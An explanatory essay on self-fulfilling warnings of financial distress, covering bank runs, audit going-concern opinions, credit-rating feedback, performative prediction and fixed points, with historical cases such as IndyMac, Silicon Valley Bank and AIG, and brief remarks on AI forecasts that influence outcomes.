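# Self-fulfilling predictions of financial distress and what they teach about AI forecasts that shape outcomes

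## What does it mean for a warning of financial distress to fulfil itself?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to bring about the thing it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and his first example was the ruin of a bank. A rumour about a bank, a cut in a company's credit rating or an auditor's doubt about its survival can frighten the people whose money the business depends on.

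In Merton's story, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing and could quickly turn much of what it owns into cash. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank cannot pay its debts. Depositors who believe it take out their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank really cannot pay. The bank is fictitious, but hundreds of real banks failed in the same decade.

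For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation". The false belief changes how people behave, and their behaviour makes it true. By contrast, he notes, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also saw that when a rumour closes a bank, whoever spread it can point to the closure as proof of having been right from the start, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

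A warning about an invented bank is easy to call "false" because the author can stipulate that the bank was sound. Real firms that attract warnings are usually in some trouble already, and their true condition may be hard to establish. In the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) therefore relies on a counterfactual, asking whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Applying this test to forecasts, we can call a forecast self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been. This definition works for weak firms as well as sound ones.

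Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely followed the facts. That seems too strict for finance. A lender may know that refusing a loan will ruin the borrower, and refuse anyway because the other lenders are withdrawing.

### Ratings, audit opinions and bank runs

A credit rating is a grade, such as AAA or BB, for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue the grades, mostly for a fee from the borrower, and downgrade a borrower when they think repayment has become less likely. Lenders and bondholders may then sell the debt or ask for more interest. Some of the reaction is automatic because loan contracts can contain a rating trigger, a term that, when the rating falls, raises the interest, requires collateral or makes the debt repayable early.

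A going-concern opinion comes from the firm's own auditor. ("Concern" is an old word for a business, and a going concern is one that keeps operating.) In the United States, under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard *AS 2415*, the auditor must judge whether there is "substantial doubt" that the firm will survive for up to a year after the date of its accounts. If the doubt remains after the auditor considers management's plans, the auditor must add a paragraph to the audit report that includes the words "substantial doubt".

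The company has to disclose the opinion in its annual filings, where everyone it deals with can read it. Lenders may then cancel credit lines or charge more, according to *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites a lawyer who warns of stricter loan terms, damaged relations with customers and further warnings in the form of rating downgrades, which help competitors.

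Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", yet creditors have good reason to read the opinion as a prediction. The auditor must also consider whether the firm's plans to borrow are realistic and whether its credit arrangements will hold, but the published opinion may help determine both.

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear that the bank will fail. A rumour, a news report or the sight of a queue can start it, so the warning has no single issuer. In Biggs's account, one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, which gives a second depositor a reason to believe the same, and so on until the bank runs out of cash, since no bank keeps enough to repay everybody on the same day. Joining in is sensible even for someone who half doubts the rumour, because they would lose little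 by withdrawing from a sound bank but could lose their whole deposit by staying in a failing one.

Merton credits deposit insurance with removing the grounds for bank panics. He reports that an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the 1929 crash, against 28 a year in the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits. But other banking laws were introduced at the same time, and thousands of banks had already closed, so we can't tell from the drop how many of the earlier closures fear alone caused. Some of the banks that closed surely had bad fundamentals, meaning the assets, debts and earnings that decide whether a bank or firm can pay what it owes, apart from what others believe about it.

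### When a correct forecast does damage

Machine-learning researchers study the same phenomenon as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and others, and the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the apology. One of its examples is a bank whose model gives a customer a high risk of default. The bank therefore charges the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

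A forecast can also be self-defeating, when publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, but if it predicts death, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies.

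The response function, written f(p), gives the true probability of the outcome once someone has published the forecast p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p.

Suppose a firm needs its lenders to renew its loans. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The lenders will renew if the published risk of default is below 30% or if nobody publishes a forecast. The firm's risk of default is 10% if they renew and 60% if they refuse. If a respected forecaster publishes 10%, the lenders renew and the forecast is correct. If the forecaster publishes 60% instead, the lenders refuse and that forecast is also correct. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that they are correct once the lenders have reacted to them. The firm's fundamentals are the same in both cases, but its risk of default is 50 percentage points higher when the forecaster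 publishes 60%.

Those 50 points are the inducement effect: how much a published warning raises the probability of failure, compared with no warning for the same firm. Papakostas and colleagues define it both as a ratio and as a difference, and here the ratio is six. The two measures can rank firms differently. A warning that lifts one firm's risk from 1% to 3% triples it, while a warning that lifts another's from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only one and a half but does ten times the damage in points. (These figures are also invented.)

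Checking the forecaster's record would not reveal the harm. The usual check is calibration, which tests whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the firms given a 30% risk should fail. Suppose one forecaster publishes 10% for a hundred firms like this one and another publishes 60% for a hundred more. About 10 firms fail in the first group and about 60 in the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, even though the second one's forecasts caused about 50 more failures.

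The reaction to a forecast can also reduce the risk. Suppose the firm has a 60% chance of default without a rescue and a 10% chance with one, and rescuers step in only if the published risk is at least 30%. A forecast below 30% is too low, because no rescue comes and the true risk is 60%. A forecast of 30% or more is too high, because the rescue cuts the true risk to 10%. No forecast is correct, and even the closest, exactly 30%, is 20 points too high.

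| Published risk of default (invented) | True risk if lenders may refuse | True risk if rescuers may step in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (correct) | 60% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% (correct) | 10% |

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call this the prophet's dilemma in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, and illustrate it with Covid-19. In their simplified example, policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Infections stay low with distancing and rise without it, so every forecast is wrong.

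Their terminology differs slightly from that used above. They call a forecast self-defeating whenever it causes itself to be incorrect, whichever way the outcome moves. In the lending example, a forecast of 40% would count as self-defeating because the true risk becomes 60%. For a firm in distress, it makes more sense to classify a warning by whether it raises or lowers the risk. The 40% warning raised the risk by 50 points, which matters more to the firm than whether the number was exact.

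The dilemma depends on a sudden jump in how people react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even a small jump is enough. In its example, the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single number is right, though each misses by only one point. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public can negate them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that correct forecasts can exist even when people react to them.

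Gradual reactions bring back the opposite trouble, of too many correct answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, which readers use in deciding whether to withdraw. The response function is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

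The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct if published. Other forecasts are wrong when published. For example, publishing 30% produces a risk of 24.6%, and publishing 70% produces a risk of 71.8%. The newspaper would be equally accurate publishing 10% or 90%, but the depositors would have reason to prefer 10%.

In both versions of the loan example, the forecaster can remove the confusion by publishing two numbers, 10% with the money and 60% without it. This is a conditional forecast, which forecasts the outcome for each possible action. American auditors are not allowed to express their doubt in anything like that form. As an example of wording to avoid, the PCAOB gives a statement that substantial doubt exists unless the company obtains financial support.

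### Knowing and causing

Firms that receive a going-concern opinion fail more often than firms that do not. This difference alone does not show that the opinions harm firms or that auditors are skilled at predicting failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 firms that receive a warning from their auditors go bankrupt within a year, compared with 5 of every 100 firms that have similar published accounts and no warning. The auditors may have used confidential documents and first-hand knowledge of the company's culture to identify firms whose risk was already 40%. In that case, just as many would have gone bankrupt without the warning. Or the auditors may know no more than any reader of the accounts and issue warnings almost at random among similar firms, and the warnings themselves may raise the risk from 5% to 40%. The bankruptcy records are identical in both cases, but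 the inducement effect is zero in the first and an eightfold increase in risk in the second.

Papakostas and colleagues consider two outcomes for each firm, one if it receives the opinion and one if it does not, only one of which ever happens. Comparing warned firms with unwarned ones is a poor substitute for the missing outcome, because the auditor's private information affects both which firms get a warning and which fail. A larger sample only measures the misleading gap in failure rates more precisely. Auditors may both know more and cause harm by warning, and for real opinions, estimates of how much each contributes to the gap depend heavily on what one assumes about the private information.

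We also can't tell from a good record whether a warning fulfilled itself. An auditor who attached a 40% risk to every opinion would be perfectly calibrated in either case. Perdomo makes the general point that a predictor which shapes its outcomes can produce data in which it seems to predict them very well without influencing them. Conversely, a forecaster who publishes a 60% risk of failure for a hundred firms in the rescue example will look like an alarmist when about 10 fail, although about 60 would have failed without the warnings.

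Anyone who trains or judges an AI system on its forecasts has the same problem once people act on them. Financial distress is a good place to study it because the records are unusually clear. Ratings and audit opinions are public and dated, so researchers can establish whether the warning came before the collapse. The outcome is usually easy to classify because a firm either files for bankruptcy or does not, though some cases are harder, such as a bank that suspends withdrawals and later reopens. Moody's has graded bonds since 1909, and the American standard on going-concern opinions applies to accounts for periods from 1989 onwards. Papakostas and colleagues could draw on more than 20,000 observations of listed American firms. The main defect of these records is that neither a rating nor an audit opinion states a probability, so researchers have to infer the risk each warning implied from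 later failures, which the warning may have helped to cause.

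## Can a warning start a bank run, and do runs break sound banks?

In theory, a warning can destroy a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone in full. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. People like deposits they can withdraw at any time, because they don't know when they will need the money. But the bank lends most of that money for long periods and can get it back early only at a loss.

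Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 depositors have each put 1 into a bank and can withdraw it on demand. The bank has invested all the deposits in assets that pay 1.5 per unit at maturity but only 0.8 if sold early. Depositors who wait until maturity share whatever is left.

If everybody waits, each depositor gets 1.5, so nobody gains by withdrawing 1 early. If everybody runs, the bank sells all its assets for 80 and pays the first 80 people in the queue, leaving nothing for the last 20. A depositor who joins the queue then has a four-in-five chance of getting 1 back, and one who stays at home gets nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by changing only their own decision.

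To pay out 1, the bank has to sell 1.25 units of assets, so every early withdrawal reduces what those who wait will receive. If w people withdraw, each of the others gets 1.5 × (100 − 1.25w) / (100 − w), or nothing once w reaches 80.

| Other depositors who withdraw (invented) | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 57 | 1.003 | 1 |
| 58 | 0.98 | 1 |
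| 70 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.80 on average |

A depositor should withdraw only if she expects at least 58 of the others to do so. A warning can therefore start a run even if it contains no truth about the bank's assets, as long as it persuades depositors that enough of the others will withdraw. Economists call an irrelevant public event that coordinates people in this way a sunspot. For this bank, a forecast of a run and a forecast of calm are both fixed points, meaning that either would come true if depositors believed it.

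However, the model doesn't assign a probability to either outcome or explain why depositors would heed one warning and ignore another.

### One threshold instead of two outcomes

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, and later Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, dropped the assumption that all depositors know exactly how good the bank's assets are. In their models, called global games, each depositor has a private estimate with a small error.

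Suppose the invented bank's assets pay R per unit at maturity instead of 1.5. If R is below 1, the bank is insolvent and a depositor should leave whatever the others do. Someone whose estimate of R is just above 1 knows that many others have estimates below 1 and will leave, so they leave too. Someone with a slightly higher estimate then expects those people to leave, and the reasoning continues upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from high values of R. If a bank's assets were so good that it could sell them early without a loss, nobody would run on it. A depositor whose estimate falls just short of that level expects most others to stay, and stays as well. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single value of R, below which everybody runs and above which everybody waits.

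A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold between withdrawing and waiting cannot tell whether it is high or low compared with everyone else's, so every share of withdrawals from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Averaged over those possibilities, waiting pays about 0.60R and withdrawing pays about 0.98, so the two are equal when R is about 1.64. The original bank's R of 1.5 is below that level, so it fails, although its assets would have covered its deposits one and a half times over.

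Panics can still happen with a single threshold, because every bank with R between 1 and 1.64 is solvent but suffers a run anyway. However, runs now depend on fundamentals and strike the weaker banks. In *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) point to several things that shrink this range. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses, and one that can borrow from other banks doesn't have to sell its assets in a hurry. "Sleepy" depositors, who never withdraw, make it less urgent for the others to get out first.

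In these models, a public warning affects depositors more than an equally accurate private one. A depositor who reads on a front page that the bank's loans are going bad also learns that everyone else has read it, which a private tip would not reveal. Morris and Shin calculated the size of this effect in 2002, in a general model where people want both to be right about the facts and to act like everybody else. If a public and a private signal are equally accurate, someone who cares only about the facts gives each half the weight, while someone who cares equally about matching the others gives the public signal two-thirds. The public signal therefore moves behaviour more than its accuracy warrants. In global games, a public signal that is much more accurate than the private ones can even bring back both equilibria.

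### Runs in the laboratory

In lab experiments, a little doubt about what others would do was enough to cause runs on a bank that everyone knew had sound assets. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) asked subjects to choose between leaving their money in a bank and withdrawing it early. Runs were rare when subjects knew how much money others would need and frequent when that amount was random. In the working-paper version, *Bank Runs*, the experimenters forced some randomly chosen subjects to withdraw, and runs were common even when the forced withdrawals alone were unlikely to break the bank.

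Whether a run happens also depends on how many depositors must keep their money in the bank for waiting to pay off. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) varied this number in *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures*. Groups settled on waiting when the number was low and on running when it was high. In a middle range either could happen, and groups tended to continue the way they started.

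Belotti, Campioni and colleagues (2024) set a tipping point in that range, at 35% of depositors withdrawing, in *Coordination failure in experimental banks of different sizes*. Their banks had five, seven or ten depositors, and the experimenters reshuffled people between banks after every round. Each deposit of 100 units paid 150 if everybody waited and 98 if everybody withdrew. Someone who withdrew while others waited got 122. About 40% withdrew at first in banks of every size. Over later rounds, withdrawals became nearly universal in the seven- and ten-depositor banks, while the withdrawal rate in the five-depositor banks never settled. Standard theory predicts no such difference, since the payoffs made the tipping point the same for every size.

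*Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether a warning can start a bank run. More than 1,200 people played a bank-run game in groups of ten or of more than 80. At the start of each round, everyone in a group saw the same forecast, which predicted either many withdrawals or few. The forecasts were random, and players were told that the experimenters knew no better than they did what would happen. A deposit of 1 became 2 if everybody waited and stayed at 1 if everybody withdrew. In the riskier version, withdrawing became the better choice once 30% of the group did it.

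In that version, some groups of ten learned to follow the forecasts, waiting after a reassuring one and running after an alarming one. In those groups, the warnings fulfilled themselves even though they contained no information. The large groups quickly began to run and kept running whichever forecast they saw. Many earlier experiments had used groups of ten or fewer to represent a crowd, so their results may not apply to larger groups.

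This result may not apply to real warnings. The large groups ran even without an alarming forecast, and a reassuring one could not stop them, so the experiment left little room for any forecast to matter. The players also knew that the forecasts were noise, whereas a depositor who reads a warning from a regulator or an analyst has some reason to think that its author knows something. *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion* found that withdrawals at one bank set off withdrawals at another only when the first bank's withdrawals were informative about the second bank's fundamentals. They spread because subjects came to expect other depositors at their own bank to withdraw.

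### What 3,984 runs did to American banks

If people panic this easily, runs should have caused many sound banks to fail before deposit insurance. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, looked for such cases in American newspapers from 1863 to 1934. Earlier studies had relied mostly on records of failures, which leave out runs that banks survived.

The researchers began with 372 million newspaper articles. A keyword search and a cheap language model removed 99.8% of them. A more capable model then read the remaining 801,000, checked whether each described a run or other trouble at a bank, and extracted the names, dates and events. Because dozens of articles could describe the same run, the researchers grouped the reports by bank and period. Three language models then classified each episode separately, and the majority vote usually decided the classification.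 The researchers also did a final manual review.

The researchers checked the database against four hand-compiled lists, including one by eight undergraduates who spent a month searching old newspapers. It contained about 95% of the listed events at national banks (those with a federal charter). Its main weakness is its coverage of small banks. Newspapers paid less attention to them, so the database probably misses many of their runs, especially those that had no serious consequences.

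The finished database contains 3,984 runs. The bank survived in 2,074 of them, just over half, and failed in the other 1,910. Most failures happened without any reported run. For national banks, whose financial records still exist, a run raised the probability of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a usual risk of under 1%.

Whether a bank survived a run depended heavily on its financial condition. Correia and colleagues scored each national bank's fundamentals from its published accounts, weighting each item using only data from earlier years. A run raised the probability of failure by 59 percentage points in the weakest tenth of banks and by about 10 in the strongest tenth. The researchers' summary from a week earlier, Liberty Street Economics' *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (2026), gave 63% for the weakest tenth. It also stated that the strongest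 banks "essentially never fail" in a run, which is slightly more reassuring than the later 10-point figure.

Runs on strong banks did happen, often because of bad news from elsewhere. A run on one bank raised the chance of a run on another national bank in the same city by about 3.5 percentage points, from a base of roughly 0.4% a year. These copycat runs were 14 percentage points less likely than other runs to end in the bank's failure, probably because frightened depositors were also running on healthy banks. A rise in local business failures made a bank more likely to fail after a run. Depositors had a better reason to worry in those cases, because failing businesses do not repay their loans.

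Strong banks survived runs in several ways. Some paid everyone who asked, or had cash delivered by the truckload in full view of the queue. Owners put in more money, and other banks lent some. In the larger cities, the local clearinghouse, an association of banks that settled payments between its members, could lend to a member or inspect its books. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and reopened, often after an examiner had confirmed that it was solvent.

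The purest cases are the 53 runs on national banks that newspapers said began with a mistake. In one, newspapers mixed up two banks called First National and reported that the one in Minneapolis had closed, when they meant the one in Memphis. A famous boxer unintentionally caused another in Los Angeles in 1910. A crowd followed him when he went to deposit his money, and passers-by took the crowd for a run and started a real one. These runs raised the probability of failure by 11 points, meaning about six of the 53 banks failed. None of the six seems to have been a strong bank. The First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, closed in 1924 after a "false rumor", but examiners judged all of its assets doubtful and depositors recovered only 29% of their money.

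The eleven-point figure is the closest this literature comes to measuring the inducement effect of a false warning, but it covers only false reports that started a run and leaves out those that nobody acted on. There may also be a bias in the other direction. A newspaper would readily call a rumour false if the bank survived, but would be slower to do so if the bank had just collapsed, because, as Merton noticed, a closure seems to prove the rumour right. Some false alarms that brought down a bank may therefore be missing from the 53.

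Even when a bank survived a false alarm, its deposits fell by about 5% of its assets and took up to two years to recover. Its lending was still about 5% lower after three years.

### Were the broken banks already insolvent?

A weak bank may still be solvent, and global-game models predict that panics will cause exactly such banks to fail. The finding that runs cause weak banks to fail is therefore compatible with many of those failures being self-fulfilling. To find out how many were, Correia and colleagues looked at what failed banks had left after they closed. The officials who wound up failed national banks between 1865 and 1934 collected an average of 75 cents for every dollar the banks owed, and 72 cents where depositors had withdrawn heavily before the failure.

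A low recovery suggests that the bank was insolvent before the run, unless closing it destroyed much of the value of its assets. Suppose a bank owes 100 and its assets bring in 90 after it closes. If closure destroyed nothing, the bank was already insolvent. If closure destroyed a fifth of the value, the assets had been worth 112.5 and the run caused a solvent bank to fail. The review estimates that runs on solvent banks made up 8% of all failures before deposit insurance under the first assumption and 22% under the second. In slides from July 2026, Correia and colleagues lowered the range to between 7% and 20%.

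Bank examiners blamed runs even less often. They gave a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, most of them before 1929. The Great Depression was somewhat different, because more banks failed in its worst years than their accounts would suggest, and officials at the time gave shortages of cash a larger role when they classified failures. Merton set his story in 1932, during the period when it was most plausible. But even the most famous supposed victim of that era, the Bank of the United States, is a doubtful example. Milton Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank" after it failed in December 1930, but later historians found that it had lent heavily against property that was losing value and hidden its losses, and that examiners knew of its problems well before the run.

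Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) earlier concluded that the main cause of bank failures is "almost always and everywhere a deterioration of bank fundamentals". That seems too strong, because if a fifth of the failures were runs on solvent banks, a few hundred national banks failed that way. But there is strong evidence against the most dramatic version of Merton's story, in which rumours commonly ruin flourishing banks.

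The measure of fundamentals also has a problem. It relies partly on how much of a bank's money came from sources other than deposits and shareholders, such as loans from other banks. This borrowing was expensive, and troubled banks often needed it to replace money they had lost. But a bank might also need it because depositors who expected trouble were already leaving. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that this item reflects both weak solvency and the danger of running out of cash. If fear of a run pushes a bank into this borrowing, the cost reduces its profits and weakens its accounts. When the run comes, the bank will appear to have bad fundamentals, although fear caused some of the damage.

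Something similar can happen to a whole city. In the same study, a run that ended in a bank's failure was associated with a fall of about 40% in local bank lending, partly because laws against branch banking made it hard for other banks to fill the gap. The surviving banks' customers would then have found it harder to borrow, and some would have defaulted. So what looks like weak fundamentals at one bank may partly result from an earlier run on another.

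Correcting other errors would strengthen the researchers' conclusion. Accounts from the period could conceal fraud and unrecognised losses, so some of the "strong" banks that failed were probably unsound. If so, the 10-point effect for the strongest tenth overstates the danger to a truly sound bank. The recovery figures also support the conclusion, because they measure what the loans eventually paid and do not depend on how the bank had financed itself.

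The 59-point figure for weak banks is harder to interpret because it compares banks in the weakest tenth that suffered runs with others in that tenth that did not. Depositors may have identified the banks that were already doomed, perhaps because they had heard about a large borrower's default before it reached the accounts. Or the runs may have destroyed banks that would otherwise have recovered. Auditors' warnings pose the same problem. Still, a warning about a weak bank is much more dangerous than the same warning about a strong one, and weak banks are the most likely to receive warnings.

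It is also unclear how far the results carry over to modern banking. Before deposit insurance, the average failing bank lost 14% of its deposits just before it closed, compared with about 2% since. Supervisors now close most failing banks before withdrawals force them to close. But the share of deposits above the insurance limit has risen considerably in recent years, and depositors can move that money by phone within minutes.

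Many of the old defences needed time. An examiner could spend days checking the books while the bank stayed shut, but a modern bank that stops paying its depositors will rarely reopen. The historical figures also suggest that these arrangements mattered. After the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, most of the remaining runs ended in failure. Its loans may have prevented runs on sound banks, leaving only runs on weak ones, or it may have displaced the private arrangements that used to save banks. If the second explanation is right, the good survival record of strong banks in the nineteenth century is weaker evidence about banks today.

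### IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank

Two recent American bank failures each began with a warning that we can date. IndyMac, a Californian savings bank with about $32 billion of assets, had grown quickly by making mortgages to people who often gave little proof of their income. When investors stopped buying these loans in 2007, the bank was left holding many of them. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer published a letter warning the bank's regulators that it might fail. Supervisors keep their own ratings of banks secret, so many depositors first learned of any official concern from this letter.

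Over the next 11 business days, customers withdrew more than $1.3 billion, about 7% of the bank's deposits. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the bank's main regulator, closed it on 11 July and named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause. Schumer replied that the regulator had allowed years of reckless lending, and each had an obvious interest in blaming the other.

The Treasury Department's inspector general reviewed the failure in 2009 and reached a conclusion closer to Schumer's, that the bank's unsound lending was the underlying cause and the run was a factor in the timing. The expected cost to the deposit insurance fund was $10.7 billion, a third of the bank's assets, and two weeks of withdrawals could hardly have destroyed that much value. The inspector general also found that the regulator had let IndyMac count $18 million it received in May toward its capital at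 the end of March. This kept the bank in the top official category for capital, so its published accounts made it look healthier than it was.

How much harm the letter did depends on the period we choose. It very probably raised the chance that IndyMac would fail by mid-July, but it probably had almost no effect on the chance that the bank would fail within a year, because the bank was going to fail anyway. Any estimate of an inducement effect therefore needs to specify a period, and a short one will make warnings look more destructive.

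The warning about Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had its effect before anyone published it. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, its unrecognised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, compared with equity of $16 billion.

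Shortly before the run, Moody's told the bank it might downgrade its rating. Partly to soften the downgrade, the managers sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and on 8 March 2023 announced a plan to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Moody's cut the rating the same day anyway. The managers meant the announcement to reassure people, but many customers concluded that the bank was in trouble. They withdrew about $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed it.

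A study of published ratings could easily miss the effect of the expected downgrade, because Moody's published the downgrade on the same day as SVB's bond sale and plan to raise money, which were partly responses to the prospect of it. We also can't say what would have happened if Moody's had kept quiet. The losses on the bonds were real, and they left SVB with so little that any bad news put it in danger. SVB is a good example of the middle case in the theory, in which fundamentals make a run possible and a public signal sets it off.

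The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. It suggested that social media, fast payments and a close-knit group of depositors may have changed the speed of bank runs. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Anthony Cookson and colleagues used Twitter posts to test the claim about social media. Banks discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their stock market value during it, even after allowing for their bond losses and uninsured deposits. The effect was stronger for banks that those losses and deposits already put at risk. However, a fall in a bank's share price does not show that depositors withdrew money, and people may have been talking most about banks with problems that the researchers could not measure.

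The best evidence on deposits themselves comes from payments between banks. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used these payments to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Correia and colleagues note in their review that runs were more likely at banks with weak fundamentals and at banks whose shares traded publicly. Global-game models would predict the pattern for publicly traded banks, because every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others can see it too.

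Only two of the 22, SVB and Signature Bank, failed that month. Most banks also survived their runs in the nineteenth century, but the banks of 2023 had much more help. On 12 March the government promised to protect every deposit at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve began lending against bonds at face value, ignoring the losses on them. We don't know how many of the other 20 would have survived without that support.

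## Do credit downgrades cause the defaults they warn of?

There is good evidence that downgrades make borrowing more expensive and tend to reduce firms' investment. Evidence that they push borrowers into default is much thinner, and the best of it comes from small Argentine firms graded by their own banks.

S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to D, for default, with pluses and minuses marking steps in between. Each step is called a notch. Investors call grades of BBB- and above "investment grade" and anything lower "junk".

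### How a lower grade can hurt a borrower

Rating triggers do the quickest damage. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage-backed debt and had agreed to hand over collateral if its rating fell. In an August 2008 filing, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008), it estimated that a fall to A+ at S&P and the equivalent grade at Moody's would let its counterparties demand up to $13.3 billion. One more notch would add $1.2 billion. On 15 September the agencies downgraded AIG, with S&P cutting it three notches, from AA- to A-. InsuranceNewsNet's *A Look Back at the AIG Meltdown* reports that AIG then had to post $14.5 billion in collateral, the sum of the two estimates. AIG could not raise the money, and the government lent it $85 billion in return for 79.9% of the company.

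The triggers meant that AIG needed cash as soon as it was downgraded, but its losses were a bigger problem. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, estimate that AIG had lost about $50 billion on mortgage-related protection and securities lending by 16 September. Without the triggers, AIG might have had longer to look for a private lender, but it would still have had those losses.

A milder type of contract only raises the interest rate after a downgrade. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied a $900 billion market in loans whose interest depends solely on credit ratings. Walt Disney's $2.25 billion credit line, for example, charged 0.115 percentage points above a benchmark rate if Disney's rating was AA- or better and 0.30 points above it at BBB- or worse. Falling from the top of that scale to the bottom would have cost Disney about $4 million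 a year if it had borrowed the full amount. The median cost of a downgrade in their sample was $520,000 a year. Sums like these will rarely decide whether a large company survives.

A downgrade can also hurt a borrower that has no such contract. Regulations keep some pension funds and banks from buying low-rated bonds and make banks and insurers hold more capital against them, so a downgrade to junk reduces the number of possible lenders. A firm with short-term debt must keep renewing it at whatever rate lenders ask. Even lenders who think the downgrade is mistaken may refuse to renew the debt because they expect other lenders to act on the downgrade, as in a bank run.

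### Manso's model: several accurate ratings for one firm

An agency that cares only about accuracy can still ruin a borrower. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, shows how, with a model of a firm that pays more interest when its rating is lower. The firm's owners can stop paying and default whenever they like. They choose the stopping time T that maximises the value of their stake:

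E ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) [δ(t) − (1 − θ) C(R(t))] dt

Here δ is the firm's cash flow, R its rating, C(R) the interest due at that rating, θ the tax rate and r the interest rate at which the owners discount future money. The owners carry on through bad years as long as they expect enough from the good ones. A higher interest bill makes the firm worth less to them, so they give up sooner, at a higher level of cash flow.

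In the model, each rating stands for a range of default probabilities, and the agency assigns the one whose range contains the firm's true probability. If the owners are going to default sooner, the agency must require a higher cash flow for every rating. This lowers the firm's rating at some levels of cash flow and raises its interest, which makes the owners default sooner still. Because of this feedback, more than one rating policy can be accurate, whereas only one is accurate if the interest is fixed.

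In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm defaults if its earnings for the year don't cover its interest, and its earnings are equally likely to land anywhere between 5 and 15. If it pays 5.5 in interest, its risk of default is 5%. The last column shows the effect of a small setback that lowers both ends of that range by 0.6.

| Rating | Risk the rating stands for | Interest due | True risk | True risk after the setback |
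|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 10% | 5.5 | 5% | 11% |
| BBB | 10% to under 20% | 6.5 | 15% | 21% |
| BB | 20% to under 30% | 7.5 | 25% | 31% |
| B | 30% or more | 9.0 | 40% | 46% |

Before the setback, any of the four ratings would be correct if the agency published it, so each is a fixed point. Manso calls the most lenient accurate policy the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the harshest the tough-rating-agency equilibrium. Investors get equally accurate information in both, but the tough equilibrium leads to more bankruptcies and is therefore worse for everyone in the model.

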